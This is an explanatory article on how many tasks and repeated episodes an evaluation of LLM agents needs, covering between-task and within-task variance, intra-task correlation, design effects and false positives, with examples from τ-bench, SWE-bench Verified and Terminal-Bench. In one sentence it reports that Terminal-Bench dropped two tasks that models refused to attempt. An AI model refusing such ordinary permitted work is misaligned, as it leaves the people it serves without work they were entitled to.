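# How many independent tasks an evaluation of an LLM agent needs

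## Tasks, episodes and the two sources of chance in a score

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as querying a database, running commands or sending messages. It reads the result of each action and chooses a next step. To measure how often an agent reaches a goal, evaluators give it a set of problems, often several times each, score every attempt and report the share that succeeded. That share depends on the agent's ability, but also on chance, both in which problems are chosen for the test and in how each attempt unfolds. The number of problems an evaluation needs depends on how much chance each of these two sources adds to the score.

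### From one request to a score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents in a simulated online shop and a simulated airline. In one of the shop tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. A second language model plays Mei Davis, following written instructions that the agent never sees. The agent talks to her, looks up her order and changes the shop's database, following a written policy. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database has reached the one correct final state (bottle returned, nothing else changed) and whether the agent's messages contained both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The attempt scores 1 if both checks pass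 and 0 otherwise.

Mei Davis's request is a *task*: one problem with a fixed starting state and a fixed way of scoring. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the opening message to the score. A *full pass* is one episode on every task of the benchmark. In *τ²-Bench*, a successor to the same benchmark, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran every task four times. Its airline part has 50 tasks, so four full passes make 200 episodes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 56% there, or about 112 successes. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) also reports results on the benchmark for one to four attempts per task.

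Researchers use different words for an episode. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial", and others use "run", "rollout" or "trajectory". "Run" is the easiest to misread, because some authors use it both for a single episode and for a full pass over hundreds of tasks.

### Why episodes differ, and why tasks differ

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different replies. A temperature setting controls how much the draws vary. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token, but in practice rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause differences. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect with 60,000 episodes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs and feature requests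 from GitHub. They ran each configuration of model, agent software and temperature on the full set ten times. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and some difference remained at temperature 0.

They also traced how a tiny difference grows. In two episodes of one task, at temperature 0, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, it wrote "search" for a piece of code in one episode and "check" the source in the other. With its first tool call, it then searched a single file in one episode and a whole directory in the other. The single-file search ended in a patch at the wrong place, which broke the program, while the directory search ended in a correct fix.

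An agent can fail a task it usually solves because of something other than the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow or rate-limited tools, retry and timeout rules, ambiguous task descriptions and scoring by approximate matching as sources of variation. In customer-service tests, the simulated customer's behavior varies too. Human annotators working with Barres and colleagues read 100 airline conversations and found 13 in which the simulated customer made an error that prevented the agent from succeeding.

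Some tasks are harder than others. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and found that success rates varied widely between tasks. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, where the agent guides a customer through repairing a phone connection, success fell as the number of required actions rose and came close to zero beyond seven. Other tasks are faulty. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart of the benchmark, τ-bench still contains tasks that nobody can solve or that have no single correct answer, despite revisions. An unsolvable task has a success rate of zero for every agent, however many times it is repeated.

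### Standard error, confidence interval and power

Suppose an agent would succeed on 50% of all tasks of some kind, and an evaluator draws 100 of them at random and runs each once. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that the number of successes has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so the score will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. This is the *standard error*, the standard deviation of the score if the whole evaluation were repeated many times with freshly drawn tasks. Wang points out that even an agent with no randomness has a standard error, because its score depends on which tasks are drawn. If one model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 52, the second may have scored higher only because the questions drawn happened to suit it.

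A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the score, usually calculated as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for large evaluations. A score of 50% with a standard error of 5 points gives an interval from about 40% to 60%. If someone repeated the evaluation many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. With few tasks, that percentage can be lower.

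*Statistical power* is the probability that an evaluation detects a real difference. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine full passes per agent when scores from different passes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Such an evaluation would still miss one in five real improvements of that size. The calculation covers only chance variation between episodes. Because every pass uses the same 500 tasks, it doesn't show whether the improvement would hold on 500 others.

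### Splitting the variance

A simple statistical model describes both sources of chance. An evaluation has *n* tasks with *k* episodes each. On task *i*, the agent has a true success rate p_i, the share of episodes in which it would succeed over endlessly many attempts. Anthropic gives the example of 90% on one task and 50% on another. The evaluator can't observe p_i directly and sees only *k* outcomes for each task, each recorded as 1 or 0.

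The model has two assumptions. The first is that the tasks are drawn independently from a larger population of tasks. Miller calls this population a super-population, and Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of his paper, calls it a "question universe". The second is that, given task i, its episodes are independent of each other and each succeeds with probability p_i.

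Across the population, p_i has a mean μ, which is what the score estimates, and a variance σ_b², the *between-task variance*. On any one task, a single outcome has variance p_i(1 − p_i). That is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when p_i is one half. Its average over the population is σ_w², the *within-task variance*. For one episode of a randomly drawn task, the two add up:

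variance of one outcome = σ_b² + σ_w²

With pass-or-fail scoring, this sum always equals μ(1 − μ). An agent with a true average of 50% therefore has a total variance of 0.25, and only its split into between-task and within-task parts is unknown.

The variance of the overall score follows in three steps.

1. Take one task and average its *k* episodes. They are independent, so averaging divides their variance by *k*, which leaves p_i(1 − p_i)/k.
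2. Now let the task itself vary. On average over the population, the quantity from step 1 is σ_w²/k. The differences in p_i add σ_b² on top, and averaging does nothing to reduce this part, because all *k* episodes share the same p_i. The average for one task therefore has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/k.
3. The score is the mean of *n* such task averages. They are independent, so the variance falls by a factor of *n*:

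variance of the score = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk)

The standard error is the square root of this. Mustahsan and colleagues give the same formula, and others make the same split under different names. Wang calls the two parts "data noise" and "prediction noise", while Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, call the part from the choice of problems "epistemic" and the part from the model's sampling "aleatoric".

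The number of tasks divides both terms. The number of episodes per task appears only in the second. An example from Miller shows what this means in practice. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the agent almost always solves some tasks, almost never solves others and is unreliable on the rest. Then σ_b² is 1/12 and σ_w² is 1/6. For 50 tasks the formula gives:

| Episodes per task | Between-task term | Within-task term | Standard error |
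|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0033 | 7.1 points |
| 4 | 0.0017 | 0.0008 | 5.0 points |
| Unlimited | 0.0017 | 0 | 4.1 points |

Going from one episode to four lowers the standard error by 2.1 points. Further episodes can lower it by at most another 0.9 points.

The assumptions can fail. Zhou and colleagues point out that cached replies or changes on a model provider's servers would make episodes dependent on one another, and tasks built from a shared template are not independent draws either. The between-task term matters only if the score is meant to estimate performance on tasks outside the list, so it disappears for someone who cares only about these 50 requests.

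### The intra-task correlation

One number summarizes the split. The *intra-task correlation* is the share of the variance of a single outcome that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

ρ runs from 0 to 1. It is also the ordinary correlation between the scores of two episodes of the same task. The episodes share only p_i, so their covariance is σ_b², and dividing that by the total variance gives ρ. In Miller's example, ρ is (1/12)/(1/4), or one third.

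Most papers call this the intraclass correlation, or ICC, but the groups it compares need not be tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the same formula with agent configurations as the groups, so a high value there means that the configurations really differ. An ICC from a paper can be used as ρ only if its groups are tasks.

Two imaginary agents, each with an average success rate of 50%, illustrate the two extremes. The first, the steady agent, solves half of all tasks every time and the other half never. Every p_i is 1 or 0, so σ_w² is zero, σ_b² is 0.25 and ρ = 1. On 50 tasks, three more passes only repeat the results of the first, so the standard error after 200 episodes is 7.1 points, the same as after 50.

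The other is the coin-flip agent, which has a 50% chance of solving each task. Here σ_b² is zero, σ_w² is 0.25 and ρ = 0. The choice of tasks makes no difference, so all 200 episodes are independent and the standard error falls to 3.5 points. After a single full pass, each agent has solved about half the tasks, and only a second episode on the same tasks can distinguish them. This is why, as Zhou and colleagues note, one episode per task is not enough to estimate ρ.

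For a customer the difference is large. The chance that all four episodes of a random task succeed is 50% for the steady agent and about 6% for the coin-flip agent. Yao and colleagues introduced this measure as pass^k (here with k = 4). In their 2024 results, GPT-4o fell between these two extremes. It succeeded in 61% of episodes on the shop tasks, and its chance of eight successes in a row on the same task was roughly 25%. That figure would have been 2% if GPT-4o had the same chance of success on every task, and 61% if it either always succeeded or always failed on each task.

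Real evaluations fall at different points in this range. When Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each, the average model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which is close to the steady agent. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, scores varied more between repeated attempts at one scenario than between scenarios, on all nine measures. The average score doesn't show which situation applies. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, describes two groups of reasoning questions on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On questions about small tables of data, the models answered each question consistently but did better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores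 differed less between questions.

The value of ρ also depends on how the evaluator runs the agent. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get a less noisy score. Suppose that on a true-or-false test at normal temperature, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, so that ρ is one third. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so every p_i becomes 0 or 1. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and ρ rises to 1. The score from a single pass is as uncertain as before, and repeating the pass no longer reduces that uncertainty.

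## Deciding whether the score is about these tasks or about tasks like them

GPT-4.1's score of 56% on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench could support the claim that the agent succeeds in about 56% of its attempts at those 50 requests, or the broader claim that it would succeed in about 56% of attempts at airline requests in general. If some requests are harder than others, the broader claim is less certain, because a different set of 50 could have been easier or harder. The evaluator has to choose between these claims before calculating an error bar.

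### Two targets

If a claim is about a fixed list of *n* tasks, the true value is the average of p_i over those tasks. The variance then includes only the within-task term, σ_w²/(nk), where σ_w² is averaged over the listed tasks. Running more episodes per task shrinks this term toward zero.

For a claim about a population of tasks, the true value is μ, and the between-task term, σ_b²/n, counts too.

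Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two targets *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy* in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST. Executive Gov summarizes benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance across a broader population of similar questions.

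A regression test is a typical fixed-task evaluation. A developer changes an agent's prompt and reruns the same tasks to see whether anything broke. A company with 40 spreadsheets to convert also needs a fixed-task evaluation, because it only cares about those 40. Wang also counts a driving theory test whose questions are public, and attempts at specific open problems such as P versus NP. He argues that in most other evaluations people care about the ability behind the score, so the choice of questions has to count as a source of error.

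At the extreme, the list has a single task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a team that wants an agent for one job of its own, improving a program that predicts late flights. They ran three agents with two models each, 52 times per pairing, and scored each finished program by how well it ranked late flights above punctual ones in data the agents never saw. Scores from repeated runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairing averages. When pairings were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that telling the agents apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. Repeated runs of the same task are the right choice for this team, since success on other jobs wouldn't answer its question.

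Even this claim was limited to flights from 2005 and 2006, the years the agents had worked with. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement remained. A team that wants to predict future flights has a single job, but the flights will keep changing.

### One data set, three error bars

In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran a small coding agent on 128 tasks, each a reported issue in a public Python project. A session consisted of four attempts at each task, or 512 episodes, and Nguyen later repeated it. The agent succeeded in 103 episodes in the first session and 97 in the second, an average of about 19.5%. An evaluator could calculate three different standard errors for a session with that score.

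The first is for the same 128 tasks. From the variation between episodes of the same task, Nguyen estimates a standard error of 1.01 points. The usual way to estimate this variation is to calculate c(k − c)/(k(k − 1)) for a task with *c* successes in *k* episodes, then average over all tasks. A task with one success in four contributes 0.25, while a task with none or four contributes zero. Only 35 of Nguyen's tasks produced any variation, because over the eight episodes in both sessions the agent never solved 83 tasks and always solved 10.

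The second comes from the textbook formula for the standard error of a percentage, which assumes that the 512 episodes are independent and have the same chance of success. It gives √(0.195 × 0.805 / 512), or 1.75 percentage points.

The third is for new tasks of the same kind. It needs the two variances separately, and both follow from the numbers above.

1. For the same tasks, the variance of the score is σ_w²/512. Setting this equal to 0.0101² gives σ_w² ≈ 0.052.
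2. The total variance of one outcome is μ(1 − μ) = 0.195 × 0.805 ≈ 0.157.
3. The rest is between-task variance, so σ_b² ≈ 0.157 − 0.052 = 0.105.
4. The variance of the score for new tasks is 0.105/128 + 0.052/512 ≈ 0.00092. Its square root is 0.030, or about 3.0 points.

| What the score describes | Variance of the score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 128 tasks | σ_w²/(nk) | 1.0 points | 17.5% to 21.5% |
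| 512 independent episodes | (σ_b² + σ_w²)/(nk) | 1.75 points | 16.1% to 22.9% |
| New tasks of the same kind | σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk) | 3.0 points | 13.6% to 25.5% |

The textbook formula gives an interval that is too wide for a claim about the same tasks and too narrow for a claim about new ones. For the same tasks, it counts the differences between tasks as chance, although a repeat of the evaluation would use the same easy and hard tasks. Those differences make up about two thirds of the variance it includes. For new tasks, it divides the between-task variance by 512, although the evaluator chose only 128 tasks. The true variance is about three times what the formula gives, a ratio that statisticians call the design effect.

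The formula is right in two special cases. With one episode per task, *nk* equals *n*, and the second and third rows of the table are identical. If all tasks are equally hard, as they are for the coin-flip agent, all three rows agree. Nguyen's agent is far from this second case, with an intra-task correlation of about 0.67 (0.105/0.157).

Adding the second session gives eight episodes per task and lowers the standard error for the same tasks from 1.0 to 0.7 points, but the standard error for new tasks falls only from 3.04 to 2.95. With a hundred episodes per task, the standard errors would be 0.2 points for the same tasks and 2.9 for new ones.

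Both sessions used the same tasks, so any luck in the choice of tasks affected their scores equally. Their close agreement therefore doesn't show how much the score would vary with different tasks. The scores differ by 1.2 points, in line with the standard deviation of 1.44 points that Nguyen calculates for such differences. If the second session had used 128 fresh tasks, the standard deviation of the difference would have been about 4.3 points. Even that figure assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful when several come from the same project.

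### Ten passes over the same 500 tasks

The 60,000 episodes that Bjarnason and colleagues collected on SWE-bench Verified measure the first kind of uncertainty. The researchers tested three language models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, which are the agent software around a model. One was nano-agent, a minimal scaffold they wrote themselves so that none of the models could have trained with it. The other was R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview had used in training. They ran each combination at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at temperature 0, for a total of 12 configurations.

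| Model | Temperature | nano-agent, mean ± standard deviation | R2E-Gym, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

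The standard deviations describe how much the score varied from one pass to the next. For Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, single passes ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Comparing the lowest pass with the highest would show a five-point gain between two identical agents. The standard deviation at temperature 0 was not lower than at the recommended temperature in any of the six pairs.

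Some differences are so large that a single pass would reveal them. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent when the temperature went to 0. For smaller differences, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of passes per agent as

passes = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the true difference between the agents. The 1.96 comes from a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes the nine passes mentioned earlier, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of passes because Δ is squared. With two agents and 500 tasks, 9 passes per agent require 9,000 episodes and 36 require 36,000.

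For a 1-point gain, the formula gives 8 passes at the lowest σ in the study and 51 at the highest, so σ needs to be estimated well. The standard deviation of a few pass scores is a poor estimate. Wang simulated five passes over 100 tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, and estimated the variance between passes. Estimates from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the individual task results. An evaluator who has saved the result of every episode should estimate σ from those results.

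The power analysis holds only for these 500 tasks, because its σ² is the within-task variance σ_w² divided by 500, which omits the between-task variance σ_b². For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, the published mean and standard deviation imply that σ_w² and σ_b² are each about 0.11. After ten passes, the standard error is 0.5 points for the same 500 tasks and 1.6 points for new ones. After 36 passes, the standard errors are 0.25 and 1.5 points.

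Two agents that try the same tasks share part of the luck in the choice of tasks, so the difference between their scores is usually more certain than these figures suggest. But more passes can't remove the remaining uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Suppose an update makes an agent better at issues in Django, a Python web framework, and worse at everything else. With 36 passes, a list with many Django issues would reliably show a gain, and a list with few could just as reliably show a loss.

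### What Terminal-Bench's margins cover

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work, such as debugging programs and configuring systems. The benchmark's 2026 paper bases its confidence intervals only on variation between runs, which Wang calls "incorrect" because it leaves out variation between tasks. The intervals indicate how much an agent's score would vary on the same tasks, while readers want to know how good the agent is at this kind of work.

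The practice has continued. Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's supporters, publishes a *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard on which the top agent scores 64.8% ± 3.1 on 66 tasks. The page attributes the margin to run-to-run variance. Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard for version 2.1 lists margins of 2.0 to 2.9 points without defining them.

The standard command in Terminal-Bench's instructions runs every task five times, which gives 330 episodes for 66 tasks. If the 3.1 points are a 95% margin, the within-task variance σ_w² is about 0.083. The total variance at a score of 64.8% is 0.228, which leaves about 0.145 for the between-task variance σ_b². The standard error for new tasks is then about 5 points, and the 95% margin is about 10 points. If the 3.1 points are instead the standard deviation between passes, the margin for new tasks is still about 10 points.

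A margin of 10 points on the top score would extend below the fifth-place agent's 57.9%. Because the top five agents all tried the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison could still separate them more sharply than their individual margins suggest.

Terminal-Bench's announcements of versions 3.0 and 4.0 don't discuss the intervals, but the way the team maintains the benchmark suggests a defense of them. Contributors propose tasks and experts review them, so the tasks aren't a random sample. For version 4.0, the maintainers removed eight tasks: two that all the latest models solved every time, two that models refused to attempt, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Any change to the task list raises the main version number, and agents have to be run again. On this view, a score describes performance on one specific list of tasks, so its margin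 of error only needs to cover run-to-run variation.

However, Terminal-Bench aims to measure more than performance on its own list of tasks. In announcing version 3.0, its team wrote that it needed "a more representative benchmark", with tasks from a wider range of valuable work. The same announcement shows how much scores depend on the list. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, and its lead over the older Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 to 12.7 points. The team had made the tasks harder on purpose, so no standard error would have predicted these changes. Still, it would have been a serious mistake to read the margins of error on version 2.1 as limits on an agent's general skill.

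Wang considers another possible defense of any small benchmark of hard tasks, which is that each success may count for more. An agent can pass a multiple-choice test by guessing, but not a long programming job. He accepts this defense for a single, very surprising success. If a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object that the sample was one. But once agents solve some tasks on a list and fail others, success is no longer so surprising, and their scores depend on which tasks are on the list, as on any other test.

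### When the tasks are not a random sample

Benchmark authors generally write problems they know how to score, and reviewers throw out the ambiguous ones. Terminal-Bench's tasks were chosen this way too. This raises a serious objection to the wider interval, because the term σ_b²/n describes the variance from drawing tasks at random, and these tasks were not drawn at random. Without a defined population and a known chance of selection for each task, there is no reason to expect 95% of such intervals to contain the true value.

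The objection is right about the 95%, but it doesn't justify using the narrower interval for other tasks. That interval is correct for the tasks on the list, but applying it to other tasks assumes that their average score is exactly the same. The wider interval requires only the weaker assumption that the list is about as typical as a random draw would be. It shows how uncertain the score would be if the tasks had been chosen at random.

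The choice of tasks can also bias the score in one direction, which neither interval accounts for. Terminal-Bench, for example, dropped two tasks because every recent model solved them. Adding two certain successes to the remaining 66 tasks would raise the top agent's score from 64.8% to 65.8%. Neither more episodes nor more tasks chosen in the same way would reveal this shift. The evaluator can only describe how the tasks were chosen and let readers judge whether that raises or lowers the score. But if the evaluator deliberately covers easy and hard tasks in the right proportions, the real error can be smaller than σ_b²/n implies.

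The best argument for a fixed-task claim is that it doesn't require imagining a larger population of tasks. It also lets developers detect small differences at a reasonable cost, which they need when testing one change after another. But if they keep adjusting an agent to the same tasks, its scores can rise because it now suits those tasks, and each gain will still look statistically sound because the interval is narrow.

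Buyers, regulators and most readers of a leaderboard need a population claim, because they will use the agent on tasks that aren't on the list. This claim requires more evidence, and the evaluator has to describe the population. The evaluator can write this description as instructions for a task author, such as "issues from public Python projects that a developer fixed in a single change and that automated tests can check". The claim is about the population if the evaluator would accept a replacement task from anyone who followed those instructions, and about the list if a replacement would change the question.

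Sometimes the population is real and countable. Suppose a company has N open bug reports and tests an agent on *n* of them, drawn by lot. Part of the population is then already in the test, and the variance of the score becomes

variance of the score = (1 − n/N) × σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk)

With Nguyen's variances and 128 reports out of 256, the standard error is about 2.3 points, between the 1.0 for a fixed list and the 3.0 for an unlimited population. If the company tests all its open reports, n equals N and the between-task term disappears. The draw here is random, so the objection about imaginary populations doesn't apply. The interval covers only the reports open today, and next year's may be of a different kind.

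## Why repeated episodes cannot replace tasks

An evaluator with 20 tasks can run each one 50 times and report a score from 1,000 episodes. If the score is meant to describe other tasks of the same kind, most of those episodes add almost no information. How much they add depends on the intra-task correlation ρ.

### From correlation to effective sample size

The variance of a score for new tasks is σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk). Let V be the total variance of one outcome, σ_b² + σ_w². By the definition of ρ, the between-task part σ_b² is ρV and the within-task part σ_w² is (1 − ρ)V. Putting these into the formula gives:

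variance of the score = ρV/n + (1 − ρ)V/(nk) = V/(nk) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

V/(nk) is the variance that *nk* independent episodes would give, for example one episode on each of *nk* different tasks. The factor next to it is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term "design effect" in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. Interviewing ten people on one street is cheaper than interviewing ten people across the country, but neighbors tend to resemble one another, so their answers carry less information. In an agent evaluation, episodes of the same task also tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of episodes from different tasks.

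Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would be equally precise:

effective sample size = nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With one episode per task, the effective sample size equals *n* for any value of ρ. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *k* gives n / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). As *k* grows, (1 − ρ)/k shrinks toward zero, so the effective sample size approaches n/ρ but never exceeds it. Each task therefore counts as at most 1/ρ independent episodes, which is 10 if ρ is 0.1, 2 if ρ is 0.5 and 1.25 if ρ is 0.8.

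Zhou and colleagues calculate the same limit by dividing the variance after one pass by the variance after infinitely many passes. For 14 of their models on 99 programming problems, this ratio ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. At the median ratio, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%.

The limit also applies when a language model rates the same item several times. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, across 21 combinations of model and prompt. Even for the model with the least correlated ratings, an unlimited number of ratings would be equivalent to only 1.99 independent ones.

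### Twenty tasks with fifty episodes each

Suppose an agent always solves a quarter of all tasks, never solves another quarter, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest. Its average success rate is 50%. The between-task and within-task variances are both 0.125, so ρ is 0.5. An evaluator draws 20 tasks at random and runs each 50 times.

1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5.
2. The effective sample size is 1,000/25.5, or about 39.
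3. The standard error is √(0.25/39.2), or about 8 percentage points.
4. The 95% margin is 1.96 × 8, or about 16 points.

The textbook formula for 1,000 independent episodes gives a margin of error of about 3 points. If the agent scores 50%, the evaluator would report a range of 47% to 53%, but the data support only a range of 34% to 66%. Even that range is slightly too narrow, because with so few tasks the multiplier should be a little larger than 1.96.

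The table shows how the result changes with the number of episodes per task. The last column gives the false-positive rate of a test that assumes the episodes are independent. This rate should be 5%.

| Episodes per task | Total episodes | Effective sample size | Correct margin | Margin assuming independence | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | ±21.9 | ±21.9 | 5% |
| 2 | 40 | 27 | ±19.0 | ±15.5 | 11% |
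| 5 | 100 | 33 | ±17.0 | ±9.8 | 26% |
| 10 | 200 | 36 | ±16.3 | ±6.9 | 40% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 39 | ±15.6 | ±3.1 | 70% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 40 | ±15.5 | 0 | 100% |

Going from one episode per task to five narrows the correct margin by about 5 points. Another 45 episodes per task, 900 in total, narrow it by little more than 1 point. An evaluator who ran 40 different tasks once each would get a margin of ±15.5 points, slightly narrower than with the 1,000 episodes, from 4% as many episodes. The evaluator would need 1,000 different tasks to get the ±3.1 points that the textbook formula gives. If the claim were only about the original 20 tasks, the 1,000 episodes would give a margin of ±2.2 points.

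### How repetition creates false positives

Suppose the evaluator in this example wants to test whether the agent's success rate differs from 50%. It doesn't, so any difference the test finds is a false positive. A test that treats the 1,000 episodes as independent reports a difference whenever the score is more than 3.1 points away from 50%. But the score has a standard deviation of 8 points, so this happens about 70% of the time. The general formula is:

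false-positive rate = 2 × (1 − Φ(1.96/√design effect))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The rate rises with each added episode per task because the assumed standard error keeps shrinking while the true one levels off.

The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this mistake *pseudoreplication* in 1984. If a researcher fertilizes one pond, leaves another alone and takes 50 water samples from each, the result is 100 measurements of only two ponds. The ponds may have differed before the experiment began, and taking more samples would only measure that difference more precisely.

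To measure the effect on confidence intervals, Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 evaluations for each of three agents based on real models, with 99 problems and five attempts per problem. The 95% confidence intervals that treated all 495 attempts as independent contained the true success rate in only 60% to 72% of evaluations. The formula above predicts 63% to 72%. When they compared their 16 real models by resampling whole problems, they couldn't distinguish 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard at the 95% level.

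Comparing two agents on the same tasks reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. In the example of 20 tasks and 50 episodes, if two equally good agents have success rates that correlate at 0.8 across tasks, a test that assumes independent episodes would still wrongly report a difference about 40% of the time. If the agents had exactly the same success rate on every task, the test would do so less than 1% of the time and would miss real differences instead. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes this opposite error for a model and its compressed version. If both are about 50% accurate and their results differ on 10% of questions, ignoring the fact that they answered the same questions makes the standard error of the difference about 2.2 times too large.

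A correct test avoids the false positives, but repetition can't give it much power. With 20 tasks and ρ = 0.5, an agent with a true success rate of 60% has about a 15% chance of showing a significant difference from 50% after one pass, and only about a 25% chance with unlimited passes. In 2014, the psychologists Jacob Westfall, David Kenny and Charles Judd described the same limit for experiments in which people respond to stimuli such as photographs of faces. With a fixed number of photographs, adding participants raises the power only up to a level that can be far below 100%.

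### Measured correlations

*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ in seven collections of agent episodes. The last column of the table adds the limit n/ρ, calculated from the paper's numbers.

| Collection | Episodes | Tasks | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 1,280 | 84 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 257 | 336 |
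| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 0.43 | 17.6 | 30 | 30 |
| Web tasks with expert labels | 200 | 68 | 0.49 | 2.2 | 91 | 139 |
| Simple web pages (MiniWoB++), weak agents | 512 | 32 | 0.80 | 13.0 | 39 | 40 |
| Simple web pages (MiniWoB++), frontier agents | 256 | 32 | 0.81 | 6.7 | 38 | 40 |
| Code repair (OpenHands) | 899 | 382 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 459 | 597 |
| Code repair, several languages | 21 | 7 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 21 | none |

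The 520 terminal episodes provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. Each of the 13 tasks has 40 episodes but contributes the equivalent of little more than two independent ones, and running more episodes on the same tasks would add almost nothing. The larger code repair collection has fewer than twice as many episodes but about 15 times the effective sample size, because its episodes are spread over 382 tasks. The smallest collection has too few episodes to show that its ρ is really zero.

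These values of ρ describe groups of agents. If one agent always solves a task and another never does, Gan and colleagues' calculation counts the difference as variation within the task, even though each agent is consistent. For a single agent, ρ would usually be higher.

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe et al., 2026) measured ρ for one agent on office tasks in simulated email, calendar, document and chat services. In a pilot with 40 tasks and 30 episodes per task, ρ was 0.48, so the 1,200 episodes gave about as much information as 80 independent ones. The paper therefore calculated its intervals by resampling whole tasks. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 63% of about 100 episodes on 20 ordinary tasks (five each), with an interval from 42% to 82%. A hundred independent episodes would have given a margin of about 9.5 points, less than half the actual margin of about 20. The wider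 margin implies a design effect of about 4.5 and a ρ of nearly 0.9. The five best models scored between 53% and 63%, with no significant difference between any two of them.

The limit matters most when an evaluation has many episodes and very few tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* uses 18,240 episodes of four scientific tasks. That is plenty for comparing agent settings on those tasks, but the sample size for predicting success on other scientific tasks is still four, which the researchers list as a limitation.

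The same formula applies to groups of related tasks. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice, has about 45 questions per underlying rule, and ρ is about 0.9 among questions that share a rule. This correlation widens the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

### A guarantee that assumed independence

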